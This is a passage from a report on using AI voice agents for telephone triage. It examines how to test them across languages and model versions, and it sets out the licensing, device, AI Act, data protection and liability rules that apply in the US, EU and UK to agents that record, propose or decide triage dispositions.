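Services should break down all these results by language and age, and should not treat willingness to use an agent as evidence of its accuracy. In a bowel cancer screening programme that Hippocratic AI describes, 18.2% of Spanish speakers accepted a test after the agent's call, against 7.1% of English speakers. That is encouraging, but agreeing to a test is much simpler than describing chest pain. The company also reports that speech recognition can turn the Spanish "sí" into the letter C, and that general Arabic systems often get more than 30%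 of the words wrong in medication names. If a group makes up 10% of callers, a service would need about 200,000 calls to see 300 emergencies in that group. That is too long to wait, so the service should test with simulated callers in each language and audit a larger share of calls from small groups.

When the supplier changes the model, a service has to start counting emergencies again. Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* advertises Polaris 6, while the company's detailed error rates above are for Polaris 4 and earlier versions. At 20 emergencies a week, a service needs 15 weeks to see 300, and the model may change again before then. The contract should let the service stay on one version until it has tested the next. The service can replay recorded emergencies, especially those an earlier version missed, and repeat the simulated calls within days. A replay can't show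 how a caller would have answered a differently worded question, so the new version should still spend some weeks running silently and then under supervision before it takes calls alone.

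## Who may make the decision in law

A service can break the law by letting its agent make triage decisions, even if it has shown that the agent triages as safely as a nurse. Many American rules let people without a clinical licence collect information from a patient but not assess the patient. Law in the European Union and the United Kingdom focuses more on the software and the organisation that runs it than on who asks the questions.

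Three versions of one agent illustrate the effect of these rules, each taking the call about the father who has been vomiting since Sunday. The recording agent asks the questions and passes the answers to a nurse. The proposing agent also applies the protocol and suggests "seen today" to the nurse, who speaks to the daughter and decides. The deciding agent tells the daughter that her father should be seen today, without a nurse hearing the call.

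### Where collecting ends and assessing begins

California has the most explicit rule. Its Health and Safety Code *Section 1348.8* (2023), which covers health plans' telephone advice lines, allows unlicensed staff to ask questions on behalf of a licensed colleague in order to refer the caller to that colleague. Unlicensed staff may never use the answers to assess the caller, give advice or determine when the caller needs to see a licensed professional.

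Recording that the father last passed urine at nine the previous evening is collecting information, while concluding that he should be seen today is determining when he needs care. Deciding that "two or three thin streaks, once" fits the protocol's exception falls somewhere between the two. Clinicians wrote the exception, but someone still has to judge whether the daughter's description fits it, and on a strict reading an unlicensed employee may not make that judgment.

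The same wording is a problem for risk thresholds, because an agent that escalates only callers above a certain risk has decided that the others don't need a nurse. Telling a caller to ring for an ambulance is also a problem, because it is advice. Enforcing the rule against that would be perverse, and the malpractice insurer MagMutual tells medical offices to train their staff repeatedly on when to dial 911.

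The section refers to "staff members" and does not mention software. One could argue that an agent has no licence and so can do no more than an unlicensed clerk, or that it is only a tool, like a printed script.

A 2009 investigation gives some support to the second view. Kaiser, a large health plan, had unlicensed clerks answer its advice line using scripts that doctors and nurses had written. The state's Department of Managed Health Care accepted the arrangement (Ropes & Gray, 2009). The department thought it might be impossible to remove all judgement from such a process, even with an automated voice system.

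It relied on several safeguards. The clerks read the scripts word for word, told callers that they were unlicensed, sent anyone with emergency symptoms to a nurse at once and had no quotas to meet. Supervisors audited calls, including five a week for each new clerk in the first 90 days. An agent that rewords a question to help a confused caller would no longer be reading the script word for word, even if it got a better answer. The department's report also lacks the force of law.

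The argument has since resumed. NUHW (2026), a healthcare workers' union, alleges that Kaiser has unlicensed clerks question mental health callers about severity and suicidal thoughts, usually in under three minutes, and that an algorithm then determines the result. Courthouse News reported that the state had not explicitly cited Kaiser for this use of clerks and algorithms, although it had found failings in the plan's suicide risk screening. The union has an interest in who does this work, but a ruling on whether clerks may ask scripted questions while an algorithm decides would be directly relevant to agents.

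### What nursing boards allow

State nursing boards generally treat telephone triage as nursing. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *RN Tele-Nursing and Telephone Triage* (2001) places it within a registered nurse's scope of practice. The Washington Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission's *Telehealth/Telenursing For Registered Nurses* (2022) lists gathering data, making assessments and planning care as parts of it. The American Academy of Ambulatory Care Nursing's *Telephone Triage as Professional Nursing Practice* also treats it as nursing and describes the work as complex and potentially high-risk.

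The boards' rules for licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, are more useful for thinking about agents. The Vermont State Board of Nursing's *Role of the Licensed Practical Nurse in Patient Assessment and Triage* (2018) allows practical nurses to collect triage data with a structured protocol, which may be computerised, and to act on the data if the protocol specifies what to do. They may not assess a patient independently. If the data do not clearly match the protocol, they must consult a supervisor before acting. A designer could use almost the same rule for an agent, which would escalate when an answer is unclear.

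Other states differ. The NH Board of Nursing's *The Role of the RN and LPN in Telehealth Nursing* (2018) allows practical nurses to triage, when properly delegated, in structured settings with predictable outcomes. The Oregon State Board of Nursing is stricter about help lines that take calls from people with no existing plan of care. It holds that a general triage protocol cannot replace such a plan or widen a practical nurse's authority.

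An agent has no licence, so a practical nurse's permissions do not automatically apply to it. But some boards' rules treat following a protocol as a lesser task than assessing a patient. The caller's location also matters legally, because the New Hampshire board requires nurses to have authority to practise in the state where the patient is. A national service might therefore need its agent to use different rules for two callers with the same symptoms in different states.

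### Calling software a nurse

Several states have passed laws on what an agent may call itself. California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, extends existing limits on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any term, in advertising or in the software, that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, so an agent that opens with "This is the advice nurse" could violate the law on every call.

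The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025), as introduced, barred nonhuman entities from using the title "nurse". The final list of barred titles in Oregon Revised Statutes' *Chapter 678* (2025) includes "registered nurse", "nurse practitioner" and six other titles with their abbreviations, but not "nurse" alone. A company would be unwise to rely on this omission, because another section prohibits unlicensed people from using any title that indicates they are practising nursing.

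Washington closed this gap with a law that bars nonhuman entities from calling themselves nurses and allows only licensed humans to practise as nurses, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2155* (2026). The Legislature's *House Bill 2155* (2026) gives June 11, 2026 as the effective date for most of the law.

Renaming an agent satisfies a rule on who can use the title "nurse", but the agent may still be practising nursing. If telephone triage is nursing, as Washington's regulator has described it, an agent that makes triage decisions could be practising without a licence, whatever it is called. Pennsylvania is making a similar argument about medicine. It sued the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI on May 1, 2026, under existing law rather than a new AI statute, according to Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem*.

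California and Texas also require disclosure. In California, clinics that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a person. Texas has required practitioners to disclose certain uses of AI to patients since January 2026, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

#### Mental health

States have gone further in mental health care, where many of the new laws restrict what AI may do as well as how it may present itself. ANA-New York's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) describes an Illinois law that prohibits using AI for therapeutic decisions and a Nevada law that bars it from filling the roles of licensed mental health professionals in schools. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that Maine allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and that Nebraska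 prohibits conversational AI from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), a California bill, SB 903, would limit psychotherapy to services that licensed professionals conduct.

Asking a caller whether he is thinking of killing himself is screening, not therapy. But an agent that keeps him talking until a nurse joins may comfort him or suggest ways to cope, which is closer to what these laws restrict. Designers can reduce the legal risk by having a crisis nurse join within seconds and keeping the agent's part short and scripted.

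### When triage software is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some clinical software in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on January 6, 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To be exempt, software must work from ordinary medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decision and let the professional check the basis for its recommendation.

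The recording agent probably isn't a device if it only collects answers and displays them. It might become one if it also analysed the sound of the father's breathing, since that could count as processing a medical signal.

The proposing agent could qualify for the exemption, but urgency is an obstacle. The FDA says a professional may be unable to check a recommendation independently when the decision is time-critical, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained what "time-critical" means. The exemption might cover advice to see someone within a day but not advice about chest pain, so an agent that gives both would be hard to keep wholly outside device law.

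The deciding agent can't use this exemption because it gives its recommendation to a caller. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) leaves software for patients and caregivers under the agency's other digital health policies. The CITI Program, a compliance training provider, calls such software "generally device territory".

An agent that makes the decision does not necessarily need FDA clearance. Under its separate policy on device software and mobile apps, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for certain low-risk functions, including symptom questionnaires that recommend a type of health facility. A company could describe its agent that way, but the description fits poorly if the agent can tell a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

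### The European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk AI systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending out emergency services or triage emergency patients. An agent on an ambulance line clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether an agent on a nurse line does, because the Act does not define emergency triage. But people with heart attacks ring nurse lines too, and the agent has to recognise them, so a developer should probably assume that the listing applies.

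A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, so the recording agent might qualify. Software that profiles people cannot use the exemption, and in EU law profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health. Giving the father a risk score evaluates his health, but storing the time he last passed urine does not.

Human oversight under the Act means that trained people with suitable authority can understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require a nurse to approve every disposition, so it allows an agent to decide, provided that someone supervises it effectively.

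Data protection law may leave less room for automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, with further limits when they use health data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's triage proposals could count as automated decisions if a nurse accepts nearly all of them without checking.

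The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, had entered into force and delayed them until December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

However, the EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies. It puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least class IIa, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death. A missed heart attack can kill, so a literal reading would put a triage agent in class III, although some symptom checkers are on sale in lower classes. Because the software needs an outside assessment, it is also high-risk under the AI Act, whether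 or not Annex III covers it.

### The United Kingdom

British law protects the title "registered nurse" but does not reserve telephone triage for nurses. NHS 111 can therefore employ health advisors without clinical training, and an agent that made the triage decision there would not face the licensing objection it faces in California. Britain instead regulates the provider and the software. In England, organisations that provide remote triage generally have to register with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services.

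Software that proposes or decides a disposition is likely to be a medical device. Great Britain's device rules derive from older EU law and place much diagnostic software in class I, where manufacturers can declare compliance themselves. The same agent could therefore currently need an outside assessment in Ireland, where newer EU rules apply, but not in Great Britain. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has said it intends to move more software into higher classes.

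The NHS adds two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy health software. Each requires a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, and a log of hazards and the steps taken to control them. For a triage agent, one hazard in the log would be that the software records an unknown answer as a "no". The standards also cover the recording agent, even if it isn't a medical device.

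| | Recording agent | Proposing agent | Deciding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California health plans | Fits the wording of the law | Doubtful, though a nurse decides | Forbidden to unlicensed staff; unclear for software |
| FDA | Probably not a device | Exempt only if the nurse can check it and time allows | Probably a device; the FDA may not enforce the rules for simple questionnaires |
| European Union | Probably not a device or high-risk | A device, and probably high-risk | The same, with limits on automated decisions |
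| United Kingdom | NHS safety standards | Probably a device, plus NHS standards | The same, with limits on automated decisions |

### What nurses and developers want

Nurses' organisations generally accept AI as an aid but oppose it as a replacement. At the Washington hearing, supporters of the title law argued that nursing depends on relationships and ethical judgement, and that nobody can hold an AI system accountable when something goes wrong. Nobody testified against the bill. The state nurses' association, WSNA, later said in *Sorry, AI, You Can't Call Yourself a Nurse* (2026) that the law also stops automated triage tools from presenting themselves as nurses.

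Pay is part of the dispute. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that nurses in Oregon and elsewhere had grown anxious after a company announced a $9-an-hour AI program for work normally done by nurses earning ten times as much. Nurses therefore have a financial reason to want strict limits on what such software may do, while developers have one to want looser limits. The accountability argument still deserves an answer, and claiming that the software is accurate does not address it.

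Developers take different positions. TriageLogic has a nurse finalise the intake, which is close to the proposing agent. Hippocratic AI keeps diagnosis out of its agents' work, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Health advises the public directly. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* sets out the case for looser rules, which is that some professional functions may not need years of training. NHS 111 is a fair example of this, though clinicians take over many of its calls.

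### Who pays when the agent fails to escalate

Suppose the father has a bleeding ulcer, the deciding agent leaves him at home and he dies. His family could blame the service, the supervising clinician or the software company. They are less likely to blame the nurse on duty, because she never saw the call. If she had instead approved a proposal from the agent, she would have to explain why.

MagMutual holds the supervising physician responsible for all medical advice that an office gives by telephone, whoever gives it. Oregon protects a nurse who delegates care to "another person" from claims over that person's performance, unless the person followed her specific instructions or she failed to leave instructions when she should have. Software may not qualify as a "person", so a nurse who supervises an agent can't rely on that protection.

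A New York bill would put more of the burden on services. Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that people could sue an organisation that deploys a chatbot giving advice that only a licensed professional may give. The bill excludes companies that only license the underlying technology to others. A clinic could therefore be liable for an error in a model that it did not build and could not inspect, so it would need a contract that makes the supplier share the cost.

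The EU is moving in the other direction. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient can claim against the manufacturer of a defective agent without proving negligence, but still has to show that the agent was defective and caused the harm. Proving this may be difficult if the daughter gave a false answer.

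In Britain, a service could not avoid liability just because no clinician took the call. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital trust owed him a duty not to give misleading information, whether or not the person at the desk was medically trained. That reasoning seems easy to extend to an agent, although the ruling concerned a human employee.

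Courts will also have to choose a standard of care. A judge could compare the agent with a competent nurse, with other software or with the protocol it was meant to follow. The choice matters most when the agent followed the protocol correctly but the caller's answer was wrong. A nurse might have heard the doubt in the caller's voice, and the family's lawyer could play the recording in court to argue this.
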